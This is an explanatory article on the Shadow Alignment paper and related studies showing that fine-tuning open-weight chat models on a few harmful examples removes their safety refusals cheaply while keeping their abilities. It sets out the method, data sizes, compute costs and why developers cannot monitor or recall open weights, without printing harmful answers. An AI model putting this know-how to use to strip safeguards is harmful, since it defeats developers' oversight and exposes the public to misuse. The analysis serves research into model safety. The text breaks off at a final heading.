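# Shadow Alignment: how about 100 examples undid the safety training of open language models

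## What did the Shadow Alignment paper claim, and how did it test the claim?

Shadow alignment is a way of undoing a language model's safety training by training the model a little further. Yang, Wang and colleagues introduced the name in October 2023 in *Shadow Alignment*. They reported that 100 harmful examples and one GPU hour (one graphics processor running for one hour) were enough to make eight openly available chat models answer almost every harmful question in their test. The models came from five organisations, and after the further training they still handled ordinary requests about as well as before.

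According to the paper, the altered model complies with harmful requests and remains a competent assistant, which is what a person with bad intentions would want. The competence is an important part of the claim because anyone can stop a model refusing by damaging it until it produces only gibberish.

Xianjun Yang and six co-authors, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 4 October 2023. A later version was presented as a poster on 11 May 2024 at *Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models*, a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The workshop abstract gives a count of nine models from six organisations, up from eight models in the original, because Yang and colleagues had added OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5. OpenAI does not publish that model's weights,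 so anyone who wants to train it further has to go through the company, which can refuse. The claim about open models is based on the original eight.

### Weights, safety training and fine-tuning

A language model is a large network of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are billions of numbers called weights, and they store what the model has learned. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs the network over an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. For today's leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of processors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts. Ten thousand processors running for thirty days use about seven million GPU hours. The models in the 2023 paper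 were far smaller and took far less computing to train, but building a model like those still takes far more computing than altering one.

Pre-training yields a base model, which continues text but has no settled habit of answering questions or refusing to. Developers turn it into a chat model with a second, much lighter stage of training, which includes safety training. They show the model examples of harmful requests followed by refusals, or they have people compare its responses and then reward the kind that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Meta put its LLaMa-2-13B-Chat through five rounds of this training, on roughly 100,000 examples by the paper's count, about a thousand times as many as shadow alignment used.

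Fine-tuning is the general term for further training of a finished model on a new and usually small set of examples. In its simplest form each example is a pair: a question *x* and a target answer *y*. The training program looks up how probable the model finds each successive word of the target answer, given the question and the words so far, and shifts the weights slightly so as to reduce the quantity

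−Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

which falls as the target answer becomes more probable. Nothing in this expression depends on whether the answer is a good one to give. If the targets are refusals, the model becomes likelier to refuse, and if they are compliant answers to the same sort of question, it becomes likelier to comply. Shadow alignment is fine-tuning of this ordinary kind with compliant answers as the targets.

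A jailbreak, the better-known way around safety training, is a prompt worded so that a model answers a request it would normally refuse. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the user has to make it work again in every new conversation. Yang and colleagues point out in their abstract that developers had built safety training mainly to withstand jailbreaks. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and afterwards the model answers harmful requests even when they are plainly worded.

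### Why a developer cannot supervise open weights

A person needs a copy of a model's weights to alter it without asking anyone. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The 2023 paper calls these models "open-source", which is the more common term but is inexact, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and Meta attaches restrictive licence terms to its Llama models.

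A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can respond to misuse by screening requests and responses with separate filters, watching for patterns of abuse, closing accounts and replacing a faulty model overnight. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management (2026)* draws the line between closed and open models at the public release of the weights, because a developer that hasn't released them can still update filters, revoke access or shut the system down.

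Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why each of these controls fails on a private copy of a model. Filters are separate programs, so a person who runs the copy can leave them out. Requests to the copy never pass through the developer's computers, so the developer has nothing to monitor. The developer also cannot take the model back, which Casper and colleagues illustrate with two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

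Hosting sites can delete a model from their pages, which hinders casual users but doesn't remove the copies people already hold. Altered versions also spread. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that one person's modification can give many users access to a model with compromised safeguards, even if those users don't know how to fine-tune. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, refers to numerous open-weight models that people have already fine-tuned specifically for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

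The same lack of central control accounts for much of the value of open weights. Researchers can examine the model directly, small teams can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and an organisation with confidential records can run it on its own machines. Yang and his co-authors also favour open release. But among the protections a company normally gives a chat model, the main one included in the download is the refusals trained into the weights. The paper tests how well those refusals hold up.

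### The eight models

The team chose chat models widely used in 2023, five with about 7 billion weights and three with about 13 billion. The last column of the table gives the amount of "safety data" the paper lists for each model.

| Model | Sizes | Developer | "Safety data" listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2-Chat | 7B, 13B | Meta | 100,000 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 7B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | unknown |
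| InternLM-7B-Chat | 7B | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 70,000 |
| Baichuan 2 Chat | 7B, 13B | Baichuan | 200,000 |
| Vicuna V1.5 | 7B, 13B | LMSYS | 125,000 |

The paper calls all eight models "safely aligned", which is generous for some of them. The figure for Vicuna matches the size of the whole training set in LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*, about 125,000 conversations that users had shared on ShareGPT. The card describes no separate safety training, so Vicuna presumably learned to refuse from refusals in those conversations. The case for Falcon is weaker still. Its developer's model card, tiiuae's *falcon 7b instruct*, lists chat and instruction data, doesn't mention safety training, and recommends that users develop their own guardrails. Before any tampering, Falcon already answered about a quarter of the harmful test questions, whereas the two LLaMa-2 models answered none. The LLaMa-2 results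 therefore bear most directly on whether deliberate, expensive safety training can be undone cheaply, while the Falcon result shows less because the model had less safe behavior to undo.

Shadow Alignment attacked chat models, although base models were just as easy to download. A base model has no trained refusals, so an experiment on one could not show how durable refusals are. Base models are also poor at conversation, and someone starting from one would have to teach it to follow instructions and hold a dialogue. The developer of a chat model has already done that work, so the attack only has to change whether the model refuses harmful requests.

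### The training examples

Existing language models wrote both the questions and the answers. The researchers then picked a small, varied subset and checked it by hand. No specialist had to supply dangerous knowledge, so 100 short examples of this kind can hardly have taught a model much about any harmful subject. They more likely changed what the model would do with knowledge it already had.

The team took its subject matter from 13 categories of use that OpenAI's policies restricted at the time. Some are predictable, such as malware, hate speech, fraud and physical harm. Others reflect a company's worries about liability and reputation: political lobbying, gambling and payday lending (under "economic harm"), and legal, financial or medical advice without review by a qualified person. A question about a tenancy dispute or a savings plan could fall under these categories. The abstract's term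 "malicious examples" fits part of the data only loosely.

The team held back three categories for testing and trained on the other ten, which included legal, financial and health advice. If the examples were spread evenly, about 30 of the 100 would have come from those three advice categories. If anything, the finding is more troubling because a training set with such mild material had so strong an effect. But we cannot attribute the whole effect to how harmful the examples were, and Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can also weaken a model's safeguards.

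### The test

The test used 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, the three categories that the researchers had kept out of the training data. They collected three responses to each question and sorted them with a rule, and then people went through them.

The manual step was necessary because some refusals look like compliance at first. In one of the paper's French examples, the unaltered LLaMa-2 model begins by agreeing to help, switches to English partway through, and then declines to provide what the user wanted. A rule that checked only the opening words would have counted this response as compliance.

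Testing the altered models on categories left out of the training set helps to show whether they stopped refusing in general or only learned to answer the kinds of question they were trained on. If the team had tested them on the training categories, a high score could have meant either. A model trained on several answers about fraud, for example, might answer new questions about fraud but still refuse harmful requests on other subjects. Such a model should refuse requests for malware, since no training example came from that category. If it complies, the training has weakened its refusals on subjects the examples didn't cover.

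The test topics overlap somewhat with the training topics. "Illegal activity" is broad enough to include much of what falls under fraud, privacy violations and weapons development, which were all training topics. "Hate speech", as the policy defined it, includes harassment and glorifying violence, which are close to physical harm. Malware is more distinct, though it is related to fraud. The test is therefore good evidence of generalisation to new questions, but somewhat weaker evidence of generalisation to unrelated kinds of harm.

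The main measure is the violation rate, which the paper writes as γ:

γ = (harmful test questions that the model answers ÷ all harmful test questions) × 100%.

A rate of 0% means that the model refused every question, and each of the 200 questions counts for half a percentage point. The researchers measured every model before and after fine-tuning, so each served as its own baseline. This matters for models like Falcon, which refused some of the questions before fine-tuning, but not all of them.

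The violation rate measures only how often the model complies with harmful requests. A vague, padded or mistaken answer counts as much as one that an expert would recognise as workable. This may not matter much for hate speech, because the text is itself the harm. It matters a lot for malware, since code that does not run harms nobody, and a chat model of 7 billion weights from 2023 was not a strong programmer. A rate near 100% shows that the safeguard is gone, but how dangerous the model has become depends on what it was able to do in the first place.

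The team graded the answers for harm as well as counting them. Two annotators scored responses on a five-point scale from "no harm" to "extreme harm". An automatic moderation service from OpenAI also gave each response a score between 0 and 1 in 11 categories, and the researchers used the highest, though they conceded that the service gives only an approximate estimate. They also tested whether the change carried over to situations absent from the training data, which consisted of single questions and answers in English. They used Google Translate to translate the 200 questions into Chinese and French and tried them on two of the 13-billion-weight models, and the two annotators continued 30 of the harmful exchanges for up to four turns. These additions show more about how freely an altered model responds and how offensive or alarming its responses look to a reader, but none of them involved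 checking whether the information in an answer was correct.

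## How few examples did it take, and does the figure hold for newer models?

After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, each of the eight models answered at least 196 of the 200 harmful test questions. Before fine-tuning, none had answered more than 51. Yang and colleagues report percentages, and the table also shows the corresponding number of questions.

| Model | Answered before | Answered after |
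|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2-7B-Chat | 0 (0.0%) | 197 (98.5%) |
| LLaMa-2-13B-Chat | 0 (0.0%) | 199 (99.5%) |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 51 (25.5%) | 198 (99.0%) |
| InternLM-7B-Chat | 28 (14.0%) | 198 (99.0%) |
| Baichuan 2-7B-Chat | 36 (18.0%) | 196 (98.0%) |
| Baichuan 2-13B-Chat | 38 (19.0%) | 199 (99.5%) |
| Vicuna-7B-V1.5 | 36 (18.0%) | 199 (99.5%) |
| Vicuna-13B-V1.5 | 16 (8.0%) | 197 (98.5%) |

The altered models' scores differ by at most three questions, too few to rank the models. If the 200 questions were a random sample of similar questions, a score of 196 would be consistent with a true violation rate between about 95 and 99%, and a score of 199 with a rate between about 97 and 100%.

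The larger models resisted no better than the smaller ones. The amount of safety data made no visible difference either. The two Baichuan 2 models, with 200,000 safety examples each, scored within two questions of InternLM, which had 70,000. But all the scores are so close to the maximum that the test could have missed a difference. One model might have lost its safety training after 20 examples and another only after 60, and both would score about 99% after 100.

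The team averaged the three responses to each question, which should often produce a fractional number of violations, yet every violation rate in the paper matches a whole number of questions. The researchers may have rounded or settled on one verdict per question, but neither would change the overall finding.

### Fewer than 100 examples, and more

Yang's team varied the number of training examples for one model, LLaMa-2-13B-Chat. It answered 186 of the 200 questions (93.0%) after 50 examples, 199 (99.5%) after 100, and all 200 after 500 or 2,000. Most of the effect appeared by 50 examples, so 100 is a convenient round number rather than a threshold. The team tried no set smaller than 50, so the model's behavior after 10 or 20 examples is unknown.

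The difference in results between 50 and 100 examples may reflect the quality of the examples as well as their number. The researchers checked the set of 100 by hand and corrected some of its grammar, but they describe no such check for the other sets. Training on a cleaner set of 50 might have produced a score above 93%.

With 50 examples, the attack used one for every 2,000 in Meta's safety training. The reversal took little data, but it was also the easier task. Meta had to teach the model to distinguish the requests it should refuse from those it should still answer. Shadow alignment only had to train the model to answer, which it could already do.

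Variety among the examples mattered little. The team kept the number at 100 and drew the examples from two, four, eight or ten categories of forbidden use. An automatic harmfulness score for the responses rose steadily but slightly, from 0.0138 with two categories to 0.0153 with ten. This fits the result on held-out categories, since a model that learned each category separately should have scored much higher after training on five times as many.

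### How harmful the answers were

The two annotators put 76% of the altered LLaMa-2-13B model's answers in the top class, "extreme harm", and 18% in the next, "very harm". They rated another 4% moderately harmful and 2% slightly harmful. The ratings show that the model gave harmful content instead of only agreeing to help. They depend on two people's judgement, and the paper has no figure for how often the two agreed.

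The human ratings seem to conflict with the automatic scores of about 0.015 from the test with fewer categories. Those scores probably came from OpenAI's moderation service, which uses a scale of 0 to 1, so 0.015 is close to harmless. They are probably low because the service checks mainly for hateful, harassing, sexual or violent language and for self-harm. A calm explanation of how to commit fraud contains none of these, but a human reader would recognise the harm at once. The automatic scores are therefore better for comparing altered models with each other than for judging how bad the answers are.

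To measure hateful language, the team used ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about different groups of people, and scored the models' responses with an automatic classifier. Toxicity rose in all five models they compared. In LLaMa-2-13B-Chat it rose thirtyfold, in large part because it started so low. Since the score cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at about 3% or less.

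### Longer conversations and other languages

When the annotators continued 30 harmful exchanges, the second response was also unsafe in 28 of them, and the share fell slightly at the third and fourth turns. Because every conversation began with a harmful answer, the test measures whether a model that has complied once keeps complying. With only 30 conversations, the true rate at the second turn could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 98%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to hold a conversation from their developers' original training, and that the altered models applied this skill to harmful subjects.

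The next table gives the results for the translated questions, with the English rates from the main test for comparison.

| Model | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2-13B-Chat, unaltered | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.0% |
| LLaMa-2-13B-Chat, altered | 99.5% | 98.5% | 92.5% |
| Baichuan 2-13B-Chat, unaltered | 19.0% | 7.0% | 17.5% |
| Baichuan 2-13B-Chat, altered | 99.5% | 88.0% | 97.0% |

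English examples were enough to break down refusals in Chinese and French. Before the attack, LLaMa-2 refused every question in English but answered nearly a fifth of the same questions in translation, so its safety training already had gaps. Baichuan 2, from a Chinese company, refused most often in Chinese, both before and after the attack. The altered version still refused 24 of the 200 Chinese questions, more than any other altered model refused in any language. Perhaps English examples do less damage to refusals that a model learned mainly in another language, though two models are too few to establish this.

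The paper's text and table give different violation rates for the unaltered models. The text reports 19.0% in Chinese and 17.5% in French, but in the table these are the French rates for LLaMa-2 and Baichuan 2 respectively, so someone probably misread a column as a row. The table also lists the increase for LLaMa-2 in French as 1.9 times, but its figures of 19.0 and 92.5 give 4.9 times. Neither error affects the finding, because the text and table give the same rates after the attack.

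### The one GPU hour

The paper gives much less evidence for its claim of one GPU hour than for its claim of 100 examples. It contains no timing record, and the appendix plots training error against training steps, not time. The abstract says "with 1 GPU hour" and the introduction says "within 1 GPU hour", so the figure may be a measurement or an upper limit. The team worked on a machine with eight GPUs. If a run used all of them, one GPU hour would have passed in seven and a half minutes.

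An hour for 100 examples is still believable for a model of 7 or 13 billion weights, given the training times reported for newer models. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), a report from Palisade Research, gives five minutes on a single processor for Llama 3 8B, and 45 minutes for Llama 3 70B. These times are not directly comparable with the hour, because Volkov trained on thousands of examples and used a technique that needs less computation. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, whereas the 2023 team changed all the weights.

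Volkov said the 45-minute run cost less than $2.50, which implies a rental price of at most $3.33 per GPU hour in July 2024. At that price, the training described in the 2023 paper would cost about $3.

That sum covers only the training run. It excludes generating the pool of 23,384 question-and-answer pairs from which the researchers picked the 100 examples, and the trial runs they needed to find settings that worked. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) gives a broader estimate of less than $200, which includes generating data and renting one processor. Even this leaves out people's time, which in a first attempt probably costs more than the computing.

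### What other teams found

Lermen and his co-authors worked at the same time as Yang's team, and neither group knew of the other's experiments. Their model had 70 billion weights, more than five times as many as the largest in *Shadow Alignment*. Before fine-tuning, it refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and afterwards it refused five. They kept their data private and didn't say how many examples they used, but Volkov, who reused the data set, puts the number at about 5,000 pairs. The result therefore shows that a much larger model of the same generation was no safer against fine-tuning, but not that 100 examples would have been enough.

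Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used far fewer examples in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, which appeared in the same month as Yang's paper. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. They then tested it on 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade each response from 1 to 5. The share of responses graded 5 rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. It was 87.0% with 50 examples and 91.8% with 100, so the additional examples made very little difference.

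Llama-2-7B-Chat, which both teams tested, needed somewhat more examples. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, its harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after 10 examples, 80.3% after 50 and 80.0% after 100. Here too the rate had levelled off by 50, which supports the reading of 100 as a round number. The results also give some idea of what happens below 50 examples, which Yang's team did not test. The first 10 examples caused more than half of the increase, but clearly not all of it.

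Qi's team also fine-tuned the same two models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions. The share of responses given the highest harmfulness grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Part of the effect of 100 harmful examples may therefore come from further training itself, but most of it comes from the harmful content, since the ordinary data had a much weaker effect.

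Results on newer models are similar. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) report that as few as 10 harmful examples can almost entirely remove refusals. They tested sets this small on the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, mixing the 10 harmful examples into a training set of about 5,000. With so few harmful examples, the outcome depended heavily on the kind used, and plain harmful question-and-answer pairs like those of 2023 were significantly less effective than the best kind.

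Microsoft researchers (2026) found that training on a single prompt was enough to undo the safety training of 15 open-weight models. The largest was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with 20 billion weights, and the others came from the DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. The prompt had no answer attached, so it is not equivalent to one of Yang's question-and-answer pairs, and the number of prompts does not measure how much training followed.

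Developers have also tried to harden models against fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute estimates in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that current methods can be undone in minutes with dozens of examples. It does not tie this estimate to a particular model or test. If the estimate is right, it is more worrying than the 2023 result, because the safety training that Yang's team undid was designed to withstand prompts, not changes to the weights.

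A team led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and found that people could tamper with every one (University of Waterloo, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*).

### Why the counts do not form a trend

These numbers can't establish a rate of change, because Qi's team had already reported 10 examples in October 2023 and the other figures differ in too many respects. Listed by date, they seem to fall from 100 examples in 2023 to 10 in 2025 and one in 2026, but that doesn't show that models are becoming more fragile, or attackers more efficient, by a factor of ten every year or two.

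The effect of study design is clearest in the one case where two teams used the same model and the same number of examples. After 100 examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a violation rate of 98.5% in the test by Yang and colleagues and a harmfulness rate of 80.0% in the test by Qi and colleagues. Yang's team counted every question that the model answered, while Qi's team counted only responses that GPT-4 rated as harmful as possible, so a half-hearted answer would raise only the first figure. The teams also used different examples, training settings and test questions. Together these differences produced a gap of more than 18 percentage points, larger than the gain from doubling 50 examples to 100 in either study.

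Murphy and colleagues used another measure, the StrongREJECT score, which grades a response from 0 to 1 on how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. No formula converts a StrongREJECT score into a violation rate.

An attacker also needs computing time, which need not fall in step with the number of examples. Volkov used at least 50 times as many examples as Yang's team but needed only minutes of computing. Volkov proposes a downward trend in computing time, from hundreds of GPU hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. However, the 2022 figure is extrapolated from an ordinary fine-tuning job on a smaller model, not measured by removing safety training. Yang's team also needed only one GPU hour in 2023, which does not fit the trend. Techniques certainly need less computing than they once did, but Volkov's three figures are a weak basis for saying how fast that need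 has fallen.

A separate question is whether larger models are harder to alter. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, distinguishes trends in the attacker's effort from trends in the size of the model, which people often run together. The difference is easy to state for fine-tuning. Let γ(*n*, *N*) be the violation rate of a model with *N* weights after training on *n* harmful examples. The series on LLaMa-2-13B-Chat keeps *N* fixed and raises *n*, so it describes effort. A trend in size would need a fixed target, say 95%, and the smallest number of examples that reaches it at each size:

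*n*\*(*N*) = the smallest *n* for which γ(*n*, *N*) ≥ 95%.

If *n*\* grew with *N*, larger models would be harder to alter. Measuring how *n*\* changes with *N* would require testing one family of models in many sizes, with the same data, training method and test. None of the studies above did this. *Shadow Alignment* comes closest, with two sizes in each of three families, but it compared the sizes only at 100 examples, where every model was already near the maximum.

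In a review of earlier work, Canale found that studies of harmful fine-tuning describe safety training as fragile but don't report a trend by size. Data poisoning, in which someone slips harmful examples into an otherwise normal training set, is a related attack, and among models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights, the larger ones were more susceptible to it. If the same held for shadow alignment, *n*\* would fall as models grew. Most of the comparisons in the review cover only two to five sizes within one family, and Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models. None of this work measures how many examples are needed for open-weight models well above 70 billion weights.

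## Did the altered models keep their general abilities, and why?

The altered models did about as well on general tests as the originals. Yang and colleagues tested all eight models on six benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers) before and after fine-tuning, and no model's average fell by more than one point out of 100. But mathematics scores fell in seven of the eight models, and truthfulness declined as training went on, so the abstract's phrase "without sacrificing model helpfulness" is a little too strong.

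### The six benchmarks

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. GSM contains grade-school math problems, and BBH (Big-Bench Hard) contains 23 difficult reasoning tasks. TyDiQA has questions in 11 languages, each with a passage that contains the answer. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a text, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

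| Model | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2-7B-Chat | 47.2 | 47.3 | +0.1 |
| LLaMa-2-13B-Chat | 55.8 | 55.1 | −0.7 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 35.0 | 35.6 | +0.6 |
| InternLM-7B-Chat | 46.2 | 48.8 | +2.6 |
| Baichuan 2-7B-Chat | 49.1 | 48.4 | −0.7 |
| Baichuan 2-13B-Chat | 57.1 | 57.5 | +0.4 |
| Vicuna-7B-V1.5 | 49.5 | 48.5 | −1.0 |
| Vicuna-13B-V1.5 | 55.1 | 55.0 | −0.1 |

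Average scores rose for four models and fell for four, and the mean change is close to zero. The reported averages match the individual scores except for the altered Baichuan 2-13B, whose six scores average 57.7, not the reported 57.5.

LLaMa-2-13B-Chat, the model that the team studied most closely, shows how an average comes about.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.6 | 54.5 | −0.1 |
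| GSM | 43.1 | 40.6 | −2.5 |
| BBH | 49.7 | 48.6 | −1.1 |
| TyDiQA | 27.6 | 27.3 | −0.3 |
| BoolQ | 81.5 | 80.2 | −1.3 |
| PIQA | 78.2 | 79.2 | +1.0 |

Five of the six scores fell, most of them by very little, and mathematics fell the most. The six changes add up to −4.3 points, an average of −0.7 per score.

### What the averages hide

Mathematics scores fell by 0.4 to 3.0 points in seven of the eight models, all except Falcon. Each drop alone is weak evidence, because GSM has 1,319 test problems and a score near 50% has a margin of error of almost three points either way. The agreement among the models is stronger evidence. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least seven of eight would fall only 3.5% of the time. But across six benchmarks, the chance of finding at least one pattern this strong by luck is nearly one in five. A small loss in mathematics is therefore likely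 but not certain.

Some other scores changed much more. On BBH, Baichuan 2-13B rose from 41.3 to 49.6 and Baichuan 2-7B from 35.7 to 43.6, while Falcon dropped from 27.2 to 20.8. Baichuan 2-7B also lost 6.3 points on PIQA. The results have no error bars, but BBH contains more than 6,000 questions, so chance in the selection of questions cannot explain a change of eight points.

Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training had limited the models' abilities and that the attack restored them. They didn't test this, and the two LLaMa-2 models, which had the strictest refusals, got slightly worse on BBH. A more mundane possibility is that fine-tuning changed how the models formatted their answers. BBH counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly, so a change of format can raise or lower the score without any change in reasoning.

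Falcon's steady average is weak evidence that it kept its abilities, because it had few to lose. It scored 26.0 on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25, and solved fewer than one in twenty of the mathematics problems. Most of its average came from BoolQ and PIQA, which offer only two options per question.

Shadow Alignment scored MMLU, BoolQ and PIQA by taking the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the model never had to write an answer. A model could keep its scores on all three benchmarks and still have become worse at explaining things to a user.

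### Ordinary requests and truthfulness

Yang and colleagues gave the original and altered models 780 ordinary prompts from four public collections to compare their written answers. A reward model, a program trained to predict how highly people would rate a response, scored each answer from 0 to 1. GPT-4 also picked the better of the two versions' answers. The team found "no obvious difference", though they show these results only in a chart.

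Because GPT-4 stood in for human judges, Shadow Alignment compared its choices with a human annotator's on LIMA, the largest of the four collections, and found 95% agreement. This supports using GPT-4 as the judge on LIMA, but the paper reports no such check for the other three collections.

LLaMa-2-13B-Chat scored lower on TruthfulQA as the number of harmful examples rose. This benchmark tests whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions, and the team used it to measure helpfulness. The paper shows the decline in a graph without giving figures in the text, and the authors describe it as a decrease in usefulness that is not significant at 100 examples. Once the model has stopped refusing, an attacker therefore gains nothing by adding more examples and may make the model less accurate.

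The altered models kept their general knowledge and stayed competent in conversation. They probably became slightly worse at arithmetic and somewhat more likely to repeat falsehoods, but neither change would make them much less useful to someone with bad intentions. The paper's section heading, "General utility can be mostly maintained", therefore fits the evidence better than the abstract does.

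### Larger losses in later studies

Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, measured a much bigger decline. Six fine-tuned models of 4 to 14 billion weights, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, lost an average of 13.4% of their original scores across seven benchmarks. The same calculation for LLaMa-2-13B-Chat in the 2023 study gives a loss of 1.6%.

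Much of the average loss in Halloran's study comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a limit on length. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.9 to 30.9 on it, and four of the other five models also lost more than a third of their score. Without IFEval, the average loss would be about 9%. MMLU scores fell by 4.6 to 10.8 points, whereas no model's score in the 2023 study changed by more than half a point. TruthfulQA scores fell in all six models, by 8.9 points on average, and Yang's team also saw them fall.

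These losses cannot be attributed to the harmful examples. Halloran mixed 100 of them with 4,900 other texts, mostly book passages for the model to continue, and trained under different settings. Training on thousands of book passages could easily weaken a model's tendency to follow instructions, with or without the harmful examples. Separating the two effects would require training more models on the book passages alone, which Halloran did not do.

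How much ability a model keeps also depends on how harmful the attacker tries to make it. TamperBench, a later test suite for tamper resistance, found that increasing harmfulness without limit can severely damage a model's abilities.

### Willingness multiplied by knowledge

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine a model's willingness to answer and its knowledge in one number:

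effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy.

Compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. Accuracy is its score on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. The model rarely refuses these questions because they are harmless in themselves. The safety gap is how much the product of compliance and accuracy rises when the safeguards are removed.

Suppose a model gets 80% of the knowledge questions right and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. The product of the two rates is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 90% and leaves knowledge unchanged, the product rises to 0.72, a gap of 0.68. For a weaker model with 50% accuracy and the same compliance rates, the product would rise from 0.025 to 0.45, a gap of about 0.43. The safeguard failed equally in both models, but the failure matters more in the first because that model knows more.

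The next table gives the formula's results for the published biology rates, before and after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. The last two columns show how another language model graded the quality of the models' answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

| Model | Product before | Product after | Gap | Trivia before | Trivia after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 80% | 58% |
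| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 89% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 93% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 97% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 97% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 | 69% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 87% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 95% | 88% |
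| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 97% | 89% |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow, and the overall trend supports this, with small reversals at 70 and 72 billion weights. In Llama 3, the gap widened because larger models knew more and, after fine-tuning, also complied more often. In Qwen2.5, much of the widening comes from the original models. The two smallest already answered about three-quarters of the dangerous requests, so fine-tuning had little safeguard to remove.

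The product is only a rough guide. A model that complied with everything and guessed among four options would score 0.25 without knowing anything. The team also warns that the number is too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless substitutes.

The results support Yang's team more on knowledge than on written answers. Accuracy on the biology test changed by no more than one point in nine of the ten models, but the trivia answers got worse in all ten, by 5 to 23 points. With 100 questions, chance could explain a drop of five points but not one of 20. Half of the 2023 benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which would have missed this damage on their own.

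### Knowledge from pre-training

The attack left most of the models' knowledge intact, and the training set was too small to add much. Its 100 questions and answers total about 18,000 words, or roughly 100 kilobytes of text. The weights of a 13-billion-parameter model take up about 26 gigabytes at the usual precision, about 260,000 times as much.

The broader superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pre-training, and that later training mostly selects how it uses that knowledge. Yang and colleagues mention it in their review of earlier work and cite the 2023 LIMA study, in which Zhou and others found that 1,000 examples were enough to teach a base model to follow instructions.

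*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the vague phrase "mostly selects" a definition. It defines *C*(*s* | *M*) as the length of the shortest program that reaches a score *s* on some task when the program can call model *M*. The hypothesis is then that *C* is far smaller with a pre-trained model than without one. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, pre-training made high scores possible, but reaching them often took programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After the later stages of training, programs of less than a kilobyte were enough.

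If refusals work the same way, a chat model already has the knowledge and skill to answer, and a small adjustment is enough to extend that skill to forbidden subjects. This is an inference, because the experiments did not include refusals.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It isolated the superficial part of what chat models had learned and added only that part to base models. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but the base models still trailed the chat models on GSM and TruthfulQA. So the later training does teach something deeper, though apparently not much of it concerns safety. Shadow alignment also did its most consistent damage on those two tests. Its fine-tuning may have removed some of that deeper learning along with the refusals, but nobody has tested the connection.

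### Refusals in the first few words

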